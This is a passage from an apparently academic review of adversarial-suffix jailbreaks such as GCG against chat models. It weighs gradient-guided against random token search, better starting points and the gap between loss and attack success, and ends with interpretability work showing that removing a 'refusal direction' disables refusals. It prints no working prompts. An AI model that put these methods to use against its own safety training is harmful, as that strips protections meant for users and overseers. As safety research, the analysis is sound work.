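The weak evidence for additivity leaves GCG's success partly unexplained. If token effects are nearly additive, a search that swaps one token at a time will rarely fail. But GCG might also succeed because its gradients identify useful tokens that a search without gradients would take far too long to find. Or working suffixes might be so common that almost any persistent search finds one, in which case GCG's success would reveal little about how a model represents refusal. More than one of these explanations could be true, and their relative importance could differ between models. Most of the evidence is a by-product of attempts to build stronger attacks.

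### How common working suffixes would have to be

Suppose that one suffix in 100,000 works. A typical GCG run tests 256,000 candidates. If these were independent random draws, the chance of finding at least one working suffix would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{256{,}000} \approx 0.92.$$

If one suffix in a million works, the chance falls to 23%, and if one in ten million works, it falls to 2.5%. Even if only one in 100,000 of the $10^{100}$ possible suffixes works, there are still $10^{95}$ working suffixes.

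However, the 512 candidates in a GCG round tend to succeed or fail together, unlike independent draws, because each differs from the current suffix by a single token. If success depended entirely on the tokens they share, a run of about 500 rounds would amount to only about 500 draws. With one suffix in 100,000 working, the chance of success would then be 0.5%. GCG also builds on the best candidate from each round. This can make it far more effective than random sampling if a low loss leads towards working suffixes, or less effective if the search gets stuck among suffixes that don't work.

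Working attacks are common on weakly protected models, as the attacks that used random characters or GPT-2's random continuations showed. For models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resist most simple attacks, it is harder to judge whether token swapping succeeds because working attacks are common.

### What the gradients add

A rough gradient shortlist may be good enough for GCG, because GCG checks the true loss of every swap it tries. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient, which takes little compute, and uses the exact loss check to correct the prediction's errors.

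Researchers can also remove the gradient from the search and keep everything else the same. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) did this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document so that the model follows them instead of the user's. On each of 50 examples, they ran two searches from the same random 20-token suffix. Both searches tested 512 single-token swaps per round for 500 rounds and kept the best swap from each round. The guided search drew its swaps from a shortlist made using the gradient, while the unguided search drew them at random.

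The two searches had almost identical average loss curves. In single runs, their final losses often differed a lot. The difference had a standard deviation of 8.4 across examples, which corresponds to a factor of about 4,000 in the probability of the target text, but each search reached the lower loss about equally often. When Pandya and colleagues averaged several runs per example, the standard deviation fell to 2.5, and the mean difference was only 0.2 in favour of the guided search.

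The gradients therefore added little in this setting. The experiment doesn't test whether working suffixes are common, because the unguided search still chose the best of 512 candidates and built on it. The result also may not carry over to refusal, because Pandya and colleagues were trying to explain why GCG fails against a particular defence, and the loss may be less informative on models trained to resist the attack.

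*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the gradient ranks tokens by loss. For each of 20 harmful requests, the researchers tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions, which gave them the true ranking at each position. They compared this with the gradient's ranking using rank-biased overlap, which measures the similarity of two ranked lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, while random rankings scored about 0.50. In attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker changes the input only slightly, the overlap typically exceeds 0.90.

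This score is weaker evidence against the gradient than it appears. Rank-biased overlap normally gives extra weight to the top of each list, where two random orderings of 32,000 tokens have almost nothing in common, so random orderings should score close to 0. A score of 0.50 implies that the whole list counted about equally. GCG uses only the top of the list, often the first 256 tokens for each position. With equal weighting, a gradient that identified the best 256 of 32,000 tokens perfectly and ordered the rest at random would score only about 0.53.

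The attack results in the same paper show a clearer benefit. Wang and colleagues compared GCG with random swapping on 200 requests, using a trained classifier as the judge.

| Model | GCG, 500 rounds | Random swaps, 500 rounds | Random swaps, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 98.5% | not run |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | not run |

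A GCG round takes 85% longer than a random one, so 500 rounds of GCG take about as long as 925 random rounds. On Llama-3, random swapping does about as well as GCG in the same computing time. On Llama-2, GCG's success rate is still at least 16 points higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that gradients bring only a marginal improvement, which fairly describes the rankings but not the success rates on Llama-2. Mistral and Vicuna are too easy to attack for the comparison to be informative.

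Experiments that alter the gradient give further evidence that it matters on Llama-2. In 2024, Li, Guo and colleagues split the gradient into the part that flows back through each layer's computation and the part that flows straight back along the residual stream (*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*). Halving the first part raised GCG's success rate from 38% to 62% on 100 requests. Reducing the second part instead lowered the rate to 0%, which is worse than random swapping did in Wang and colleagues' tests. Neither change would have had much effect if the shortlist made no difference.

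One reason the standard shortlist is poor is that it confuses direction with distance. Xu and colleagues point out that GCG ranks a swap from embedding $e_i$ to $e_v$ by

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} \cdot (e_v - e_i) = \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \, \|e_v - e_i\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the swap and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Suppose the gradient has length 1. A token 4 units away with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2, while a token 1 unit away with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. GCG ranks the distant token higher, although most of the movement is sideways and the straight-line estimate is least reliable over long distances.

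Xu and colleagues instead shortlist tokens by direction and only then favour larger steps. In their ablation, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of rounds from 702 to 620. A new loss that also penalises refusals after the compliant opening brought success to 100% in 261 rounds. The same step removed a target opening in which the model admitted that its answer was harmful, so the new loss may not explain all of the improvement. But changing the search's objective helped much more than improving the ranking.

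### Random search and the starting point

Some successful attacks use no gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search. This method changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes an agreeable first word more probable. The attack also used a hand-written prompt and, in its final version, started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. GPT-4 judged the replies to 50 requests.

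| Model | Hand-written prompt alone | With random search | With random search and a better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on every request, so a 100% success rate is not always evidence about the search. The prompt never worked without the search on the two Llama models, but it may still have made working suffixes much more common than they would be after a bare request. Random search also changes several tokens at once, so its success doesn't show that single swaps would have been enough.

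If working suffixes were scattered at random, a suffix close to an old success would be no more likely to work than any other, and the benefit of a better start would be hard to explain. Additivity alone also makes it hard to explain, because a search on an additive score can reach the best suffix from anywhere, so a good start would only save time. That can matter when steps are limited, but the result fits better with a landscape where working suffixes cluster in regions that some searches fail to reach.

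Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect. They fine-tuned the target model to make it less safe, saving versions along the way. They attacked the least safe version first, then used each successful suffix as the starting point for attacking a slightly safer version, until they were back at the original model. Within 1,000 rounds, this raised the success rate of random swapping from 37.5% to 99.5% on Llama-2 and from 47.0% to 76.5% on Llama-3. Working suffixes therefore existed for at least 199 of the 200 requests on Llama-2, but ordinary random swapping failed to find one for most of those requests.

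Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied the length of the suffix on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 steps for each run. Suffixes of 25 tokens did best, and longer ones scored worse on average. This is evidence against simple additivity, in which each position contributes to the score separately. If that were the case and the starting filler were neutral, a longer suffix would offer more places for an easy improvement, so the same number of steps should raise the score at least as much. Either the extra filler itself lowers the score or the tokens interfere with one another.

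### How much each token and its position matter

If most of a suffix were padding, working suffixes would be much more common than their length suggests. *Mask-GCG* found few tokens that it could safely remove. It also learned a weight for each token's importance, and in most cases it rated more than 83% of the tokens as high-impact, or about 17 in a suffix of 20.

This does not rule out working attacks being common, because a token can be important without being irreplaceable. If each of 17 positions needed one exact token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random suffix would work with probability $10^{-85}$. If half the vocabulary would do in each position, independently of the others, one random suffix in 131,072 would work, which is close to the rate in the earlier example. If only a tenth would do, the rate would be one in $10^{17}$. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to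 replace tokens in working suffixes with random ones and count how often the attack still succeeds, whereas *Mask-GCG* only weakens or removes tokens.

Token position also matters. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible point in each of 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, ran 100 rounds of GCG at each point, and recorded the final loss. The end of the request, where a suffix normally goes, never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence against suffixes than it sounds, because if each request had 20 equally good insertion points, as a 19-token request would, there would still be about an 8% chance that the end never came first in 50 requests.

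The attack results are stronger. Jeong and colleagues spread 20 tokens across the request, favouring positions where the model's attention to inserted tokens was highest. This raised GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B and from 66.7% to 80.0% on average over six models, though the rate did not change on Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5. Successful attacks on Llama-2-7B also took fewer rounds, averaging 41 instead of 138.

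The most promising points were largely the same before and after the search optimised the tokens, so they depend mainly on the request and the model. This is equally compatible with the broader, position-dependent kind of additivity, since some positions could carry larger values, and with abundance, if working combinations are more common at some points than at others. The finding does show that the success rate of an ordinary suffix search can understate how vulnerable a model is.

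### Many short searches or one long one

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared one long greedy run, which follows a single line of search, with several runs that used the same total number of swaps. They wanted one suffix that would work on many requests, so they optimised it on 20 and tested it on 200. Standard GCG made 500 successive swaps. The broader method made ten short runs, continued the four most promising, and then chose one suffix from all the results. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three repetitions. With both methods, the prompt also told the model how to begin its reply, which gave the suffix some help.

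If the score were additive, the short runs would all head towards the same best suffix, and there would be little reason to make more than one. If suffixes were drawn blindly, splitting the draws into ten runs would make no difference. The benefit of several runs suggests an intermediate case, in which single swaps make progress but some runs settle in poor regions. Performance often peaked at around ten runs, perhaps because additional runs left too few swaps to develop the best suffixes. Results on a second model also favour the broader method, but the table reporting them still contains placeholder standard deviations.

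Part of the gain came from choosing the final suffix differently. In one variant, Xiao and colleagues kept the method for choosing which runs to continue but picked the suffix with the lowest average loss over the 20 requests, which succeeded on 55.0% of the test requests. When they also considered how many requests had reached a low loss and how high the loss remained on the hardest ones, the success rate was 78.7%. So the suffix with the lowest average loss was often not the best attack.

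### Low loss and actual success

The average loss across requests is misleading because the loss on a request doesn't drop to zero once the model gives a harmful reply. The search can keep lowering the loss on requests where the attack already works while the attack still fails on the difficult ones.

Even on a single request, a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and colleagues found that GCG made the model produce the exact target opening for 54% of requests, but a trained classifier counted only 38% of the attacks as successful. Better optimisation, in their strongest method, raised these figures to 87% and 68% but did not close the gap between them. So for at least 16% of requests with GCG and 19% with the strongest method, the model gave the exact target opening but no harmful answer.

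Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very long suffixes often failed in a different way, by leading the model to answer an unrelated question. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate of any length tested, although they did not have the lowest probability of an agreeable first word.

Wang and colleagues note that a harmful reply can begin with words other than the target, so a suffix can also work despite a high loss. Suffixes that produce harmful answers might therefore be more common than suffixes with a low loss. Good structure could explain how GCG reaches a low loss, while the abundance of working suffixes could explain some of its successful attacks. An experiment that records only loss or only attack success could miss this.

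### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments includes blind sampling with the same budget, which would be the most informative control. This would involve drawing 256,000 fresh random suffixes, scoring each one, and comparing the best results with those of guided and unguided swapping. Further tests would be to measure how much results vary across restarts and to search for pairs of swaps that help only together.

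| Comparison | If token effects nearly add up | If working suffixes are common |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling with the same budget | Much higher loss than swapping | About as many successes as swapping |
| Restarts from different suffixes | Similar final losses and many shared tokens | Frequent success with few shared tokens |
| Pairs of swaps that help only together | Very rare | Could be common |

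If unguided swapping did much better than blind sampling, the landscape would have useful structure even if gradients added nothing. Comparing losses would take fairly little compute, but measuring how common successful suffixes are would be harder. If one suffix in 100,000 works, 256,000 draws would contain only two or three successes, and a judge that wrongly flagged even one reply in 1,000 would add about 256 false ones, so people would have to check every flagged reply.

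The researcher should report the spread of the restarts' final losses as well as their success rate. The large differences between single runs in Pandya and colleagues' experiment suggest that chance can lead searches to very different end points, at least for prompt injection. If effects were nearly additive, such differences would be small once the searches had run for enough rounds to settle.

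Testing pairs of swaps requires a suffix that no single swap can improve. Confirming this for 20 positions and 100,000 tokens takes about two million trials, nearly eight times as many as a normal GCG run. The suffix then has roughly two trillion possible pairs of swaps, so the researcher can test only a sample. If none of 100,000 random pairs helped, the true share of helpful pairs would probably be below 3 in 100,000, but that could still leave about 60 million of them. The sample should therefore include many pairs in neighbouring positions, where interactions are strongest in ordinary text.

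## What would additive token effects imply about how refusal is represented?

If the missing tests showed that token effects on the refusal gap add up almost exactly, more than one representation of refusal could explain the result. The model might store refusal as a single direction in its residual stream, with each suffix token pushing the state some distance along it, but some models that work quite differently would also have additive token effects. A model can also use fixed directions for refusal and still have token effects that don't add up. To see how much we could learn from the scores, it helps to start from possible representations and work out the scores each would produce. The derivations are elementary, but only the attention formula comes from a published source.

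### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, all but 16 of them from the last two years.

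The strong version of the hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak version holds that some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and set of inputs in every such claim, and to state whether the model's later computation uses the feature or they can merely read it from the model's state.

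Whether a representation appears linear can depend on which feature is tested. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Similarly, a model might represent "this request is harmful" linearly but not "the reply will be a refusal".

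A linear representation can have more than one dimension. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A feature that needs two or more dimensions can meet both conditions.

The word "direction" is ambiguous too. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that it can mean a readout, which turns the state into a number, or a displacement, which is a change in the state. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. For example, the readout $w = (1, 1)$ and the displacement $d = (3, 1)$ have the product $w \cdot d = 4$. If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the displacement becomes $(6, 1)$, and the readout has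 to become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same readings. Their product is still 4, but the angle between them grows from 27 to 54 degrees. Token effects on the gap depend only on products like $w \cdot d$, so we can't learn the length of either vector or the angle between them by measuring those effects.

### One direction

Let $h$ be the model's state just before it replies, and suppose that the refusal gap is a linear readout of that state plus a constant:

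$$G(h) = w \cdot h + b.$$

Suppose also that adding token $t$ to the suffix always shifts the state by the same vector $d(t)$. After $k$ tokens, the gap has changed by

$$G(h_k) - G(h_0) = w \cdot (h_k - h_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w \cdot d(t_i).$$

Each token contributes a fixed amount, so the score is additive. If the shift also depends on the token's position, the contribution becomes $w \cdot d_i(t)$, and the score is still additive, but in the broader, position-dependent sense.

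The constant $b$ cancels out of every change in the gap, so two models with very different constants could have identical token effects. But *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that researchers who steer a model's refusals can't ignore $b$, because a state of all zeros doesn't naturally represent the absence of refusal. An attacker can't ignore it either, since it helps determine the initial size of the gap.

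The derivation rests on two assumptions, a linear readout and fixed shifts, and the architecture nearly guarantees the first at the last layer. For one refusal word $r$ and one compliance word $a$, the gap is

$$\ell_r - \ell_a = (u_r - u_a) \cdot h,$$

where $u_r$ and $u_a$ are the vectors that the final matrix uses to compute the two logits. (Most models rescale the state just before this step, so the formula is exact only for the rescaled state.) Lee and colleagues note that the theoretical results on linear representation cover only this last layer, although experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

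An additive score would therefore mainly be evidence for the fixed shifts, which the architecture does not guarantee. It would add little to what we already know about the readout.

### Several directions

Now suppose that refusal depends on $m$ directions and that the model adds up the readings with weights $c_j$. Then

$$G(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \,(w_j \cdot h) + b = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j w_j\Big) \cdot h + b.$$

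The bracket is a single vector, so the score is again additive when the shifts are fixed. For example, one model might have a single reading for harm, which token A lowers by 3 and token B by 2. Another might have separate readings for violence and illegality, with A lowering the first by 3 and B lowering the second by 2. In both models, A reduces the gap by 3 logits, B by 2 and the pair by 5. Measuring only the gap therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many tokens are tested.

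A refusal cone, in which positive combinations of several directions all influence refusal, is compatible with an additive score as long as the model sums its readings along those directions. Choosing perpendicular directions doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other.

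Researchers could learn more by measuring how each token changes several outputs, such as the logits of three refusal words. If all three logits depended on one internal reading, every token would produce the same pattern of changes at a different strength. Token A might lower the three logits by 3, 2 and 1, and token B by 1.5, 1 and 0.5. A token that lowered them by 0, 1 and 3 would require a second reading. The number of independent patterns (the rank of the table of token effects) is a lower bound on the number of readings. Some of those readings might have nothing to do with refusal, however, because a token can make "Sorry" more likely relative to "I cannot" without making the model any more likely to help.

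### Diminishing returns from attention

The earlier example of tokens competing for a fixed total of attention follows a simple general formula. Suppose that in one attention head the request has a total weight of $C$ before the softmax scales the weights to add up to 1, and that each suffix token has a fixed weight of its own. If the suffix weights add up to $A$, the suffix takes a share of the attention equal to

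$$\frac{A}{C + A}.$$

With $C = 10$ and suffix tokens of weight 2, one token has a share of 0.167, two have 0.286 and three have 0.375, so the gain from each added token falls from 0.167 to 0.119 to 0.089.

This pattern holds for any positive weights. The slope of the share with respect to $A$ is $C/(C+A)^2$, which is positive and falls as $A$ grows. A larger set of suffix tokens has a larger $A$, so adding a given token to it raises the share by less. The share is therefore monotone and submodular.

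To get from the share to the refusal gap, suppose that the gap is a linear readout of the head's output. Let the request's content have a reading of $\rho$ and the suffix's content a reading of $\sigma$. The head's average reading is

$$\frac{C\rho + A\sigma}{C + A} = \rho - (\rho - \sigma)\,\frac{A}{C + A}.$$

If the readout is 6 on the request and 0 on the suffix, the three tokens lower the gap by 1.00, 0.71 and 0.54 in turn. This model represents refusal along a single direction and reads it linearly, but the softmax gives its token effects diminishing returns. The same tokens would also have diminishing returns if the readout measured the language or tone of the reply. A researcher who found diminishing returns for refusal should therefore test the same tokens on an unrelated behaviour before concluding anything about refusal.

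Token effects depart further from additivity when the suffix attracts more attention. In a pool of 20 tokens of weight 2, the last token added has only 5% of the effect it would have alone, so the curvature is 0.95 and greedy search is guaranteed to reach about 65% of the best possible effect. With weights of 0.1, the last token has 71% of its solo effect, the curvature is 0.29, and the guarantee rises to about 87%.

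The curvature disappears when we divide the suffix's share by the request's share. This ratio is $A/C$, which is exactly additive, so choosing tokens greedily finds the best set in this model, even though the curvature alone would guarantee much less.

These results assume that every suffix token carries the same content. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, give each token two numbers, an importance $s$ and a value $v$, and model the output of a transformer classifier as

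$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\, v(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}}.$$

Here $e^{s}$ is the attention weight and $v$ is the reading. Returns can also increase when tokens have different readings. Suppose the request has weight 10 and a reading of 1. Token B has weight 10 and a reading of 0, so adding it lowers the average to 0.5. Token A has the same weight and reading as the request, so adding it alone doesn't change the average. Adding it after B raises the average to 0.67, because it takes attention away from B. A second copy of A raises the average only to 0.75. Monotonicity fails because A undoes part of the attack, and submodularity fails because the second copy undoes less of it than the first.

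Leemann and colleagues also prove that a transformer without position information cannot compute an additive score on texts of varying length, apart from trivial cases. The average of five identical items equals the average of one, so the transformer gives the same output for "perfect" repeated five times as for "perfect" once, while an additive score would count the word five times. Ordinary models have position information, but the result seems to hold for them in practice. When the researchers trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial text whose labels followed an additive rule, the models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" appeared more times. On sentiment classifiers, the two-number formula predicted the effect of deleting up to ten tokens with as much as 70% less error than the next best method.

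The theorem is less of an obstacle to additivity in jailbreaks than it seems. A jailbreak always includes the request, so repeating a suffix token does change the average, although each copy changes it less. GCG also keeps the length of the suffix fixed. If all $L$ suffix tokens have the same attention weight $a$, the average reading becomes

$$\frac{C\rho + a \sum_{i=1}^{L} \sigma(t_i)}{C + La}.$$

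The denominator is now constant, so the score is exactly additive in the choice of tokens. An attacker could therefore see diminishing returns when adding tokens to a suffix but additive effects when swapping tokens in a suffix of fixed length, even on the same model. Equal weights are a strong assumption, and beyond the first layer a token's weight also depends on the tokens before it. Still, researchers should test additions and swaps separately.

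### Refusal when any one of several checks fires

A model might instead refuse whenever any one of several checks fires. Suppose it has two checks, each a linear readout along its own direction, and refuses if either reading is above 0. Both readings start at 2. Token A lowers the first by 2, token B lowers the second by 2, and token C lowers both by 0.5. The attacker can use two tokens and tries to lower the higher reading.

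| Tokens | Check 1 | Check 2 | Higher reading | Sum of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A and C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy search picks C first because it is the only token that lowers the higher reading by itself. Adding A or B to C doesn't improve the result, so the search stops at 1.5 and the model still refuses. A and B together would have brought both readings to 0.

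If the model refused based on the sum of the two readings, greedy building would pick A, then B, and succeed. The directions, starting levels and token effects are the same in both cases, which differ only in how the last step combines the readings. Strong interactions in the refusal gap are therefore not evidence against linear directions, and additivity is not evidence that there is only one direction.

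Greedy search can still defeat the two checks if the suffix is allowed to be longer. If C has the same effect each time it appears, four copies bring both readings to 0. That is twice as many tokens as the best solution uses, which may not matter to an attacker. Tokens that weaken every check a little could therefore explain some greedy successes on models whose refusals are far from additive.

The two checks fit a distinction that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws between three ways components of a network can combine. In an OR gate either input is enough, in an AND gate both are necessary, and in an ADDER gate their effects sum. Refusal that any check can trigger is an OR gate. For the attacker it works as an AND gate, because the model complies only if no check triggers refusal.

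Chen and colleagues show that researchers who disable one component at a time can miss inputs to an OR gate, since the other input keeps the gate on. Methods that estimate each component's effect from a gradient miss those inputs entirely. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function. Researchers who instead start from a disrupted network and restore one component at a time find OR gates but can miss AND gates.

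The same reasoning suggests a simple test for each token, which is to add it to an empty suffix, remove it from a finished one, and compare the two effects. If tokens A and B together lower the gap by 2, the results would be as follows.

| How the tokens combine | Effect of adding A alone | Effect lost by removing A from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up, 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Both tokens are necessary | 0 | 2 |
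| Either token is enough | 2 | 0 |

*Mask-GCG* made only the second measurement, which left its results ambiguous. The comparison needs only two extra trials per token, but it can miss interactions in longer suffixes because a token may strengthen one neighbour's effect and weaken another's by the same amount.

### Working backwards from an additive score

An additive score fits a model with one refusal direction, where each token shifts the representation by a fixed amount and refusal is read out linearly. But the score could be additive even if both assumptions were false. Suppose the model stores a positive number that starts at 8, and the refusal score is its base-2 logarithm. Token A halves the number and token B quarters it, so A always lowers the score by 1 and B always lowers it by 2. These effects add exactly because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Yet the readout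 isn't linear, and the shifts in the stored number aren't fixed, since A subtracts 4 when the number is 8 and only 1 when it is 2.

Tokens can also interact in ways that the gap doesn't register. Write the state after adding a set of tokens $S$ as

$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{t \in S} d(t) + e(S),$$

where $e(S)$ collects all the interactions. The gap is additive whenever $w \cdot e(S) = 0$, however large $e(S)$ is. In Llama-3.1-8B the state has 4,096 dimensions, and a linear readout measures only one combination of them. Two tokens might together change the topic of the reply without any joint effect on the first word.

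Interactions that do affect the gap may cancel each other out. Suppose A and B compete for attention in one head, which reduces their combined effect by 0.5 logits, but strengthen each other in another head, which increases it by 0.5 logits. Their total effect then looks additive. On a different request, the first head might matter less, and the two interactions would no longer cancel.

Small changes look additive in almost any smooth model. Suppose A and B shift the state by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. A Taylor expansion approximates the gap by its slope at the starting state plus correction terms for curvature. The slope gives each token a separate effect, and the main interaction between them is

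$$\delta_A^{\top} H\, \delta_B,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the gap. If both shifts become ten times smaller, the separate effects shrink about tenfold but the interaction shrinks a hundredfold. An interaction of 1 logit between tokens that close 3 and 2 logits is 20% of their combined separate effects. For tokens a tenth as strong, it would be only 2%. Evidence of additivity is therefore worth much more if the tokens together close most of the gap.

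An experiment that makes only small changes can also miss a check completely. Suppose that one check reads 3 and another reads 1, that either can trigger refusal, and that several tokens each lower the first check by 1. The first token lowers the higher reading from 3 to 2, and the second lowers it to 1. The third has no effect because the second check, still at 1, now keeps the model refusing. In an experiment with pairs of tokens, the effects would add perfectly and the second check would go undetected.

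The choice of tokens and requests similarly limits the conclusion. Li and Liu's single-token scores ranked tokens well within small pools of fairly probable candidates, but over the full vocabulary the scores explained only 17% to 47% of the variation in how much single tokens narrowed the gap. Token effects can likewise look additive in a pool that happens to leave out the tokens that interact.

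Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) report in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that one direction captures Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests, while its mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and span more dimensions. Token effects that are additive on harmful requests might therefore not be additive on harmless ones.

If token effects proved additive across strong tokens, varied pools and many requests, that would support the claim that each token changes the gap by a roughly fixed amount, though only within the range tested. Greedy search would then find a nearly optimal suffix among the tokens tested. Any effects that depend on combining particular tokens from that set would have to change the gap little on net.

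Additive token effects would not establish the overall shape of the safety objective, meaning the full set of internal states in which the model refuses. The boundary of that set could be flat, gently curved or made up of several flat pieces that meet at corners. All three shapes would produce almost the same token effects as long as the changes to the state were small and stayed away from any corner. Researchers could tell the shapes apart only by pushing the state much further, in many directions, or by changing it directly inside the network.

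## What do experiments inside models show about the geometry of refusal?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its internal state partway through a computation and see whether it still refuses. In 2024, researchers used this method to find a single direction that switches refusal off and on in many chat models. Later experiments found other directions that control refusal, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. The results fit best with several internal mechanisms feeding a fairly simple final decision. Experiments suggest adversarial suffixes work largely by drawing the model's attention away from the request.

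### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and position, they then subtracted one average state from the other:

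$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h(x).$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one instruction, so this difference of means points along whatever separates the two groups. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction, and the researchers used 64 additional instructions to pick the most effective candidate for each model.

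They tested the chosen direction in two ways. In the removal test, they subtracted the part of the state that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

For example, the state $(5, 10)$ has a reading of 11 along $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting $11\hat r = (6.6, 8.8)$ leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which has a reading of 0. The researchers did this at every layer and token position, so the model could never use the direction. In the addition test, they added $r$ to the state at the layer where they had found that direction.

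Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

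Removing the direction worked less well on some models when they had a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues measured this with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a trained judge. On Llama-2-7B, removal succeeded on 79.9% of requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with the model's default one, which contains safety guidelines. On the 70B version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference on Qwen-7B. With its default system prompt, Llama 2 can therefore resist many harmful requests even when it can't use this direction.

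The difference of two averages is always a single vector, so finding one this way doesn't show that a model has only one refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and note that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

### Other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than averaging states, to find refusal directions. They looked for a direction that, when removed, makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and, when added, makes it refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions were about as effective as those from averaging and had fewer side effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points, while removing the optimised one lowered it by 2.9.

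They then searched for refusal cones, in which every positive combination of several perpendicular directions affects refusal. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. This decline was slower in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their wider residual streams have room for more distinct directions.

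A single linear readout can produce a refusal cone. Suppose the model refuses when $w \cdot h$ is above zero, with $w = (1, 1, 1)$ and $h = (4, 4, -4)$. Removing either of the first two coordinates lowers the readout from 4 to 0, and removing the direction of any positive combination of the two lowers it to 0 or below. Adding any of these directions to a harmless state raises the readout. The two coordinates therefore span a refusal cone, even though the model uses only one readout to decide. So we can learn from a cone which changes to the state affect refusal, but not how many separate mechanisms the model has.

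Wollschläger and colleagues use a more informative test of independence. Because perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, they call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the state unchanged at every layer. (The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones.) They trained new directions to be as nearly independent as possible of the averaged direction and of one another.

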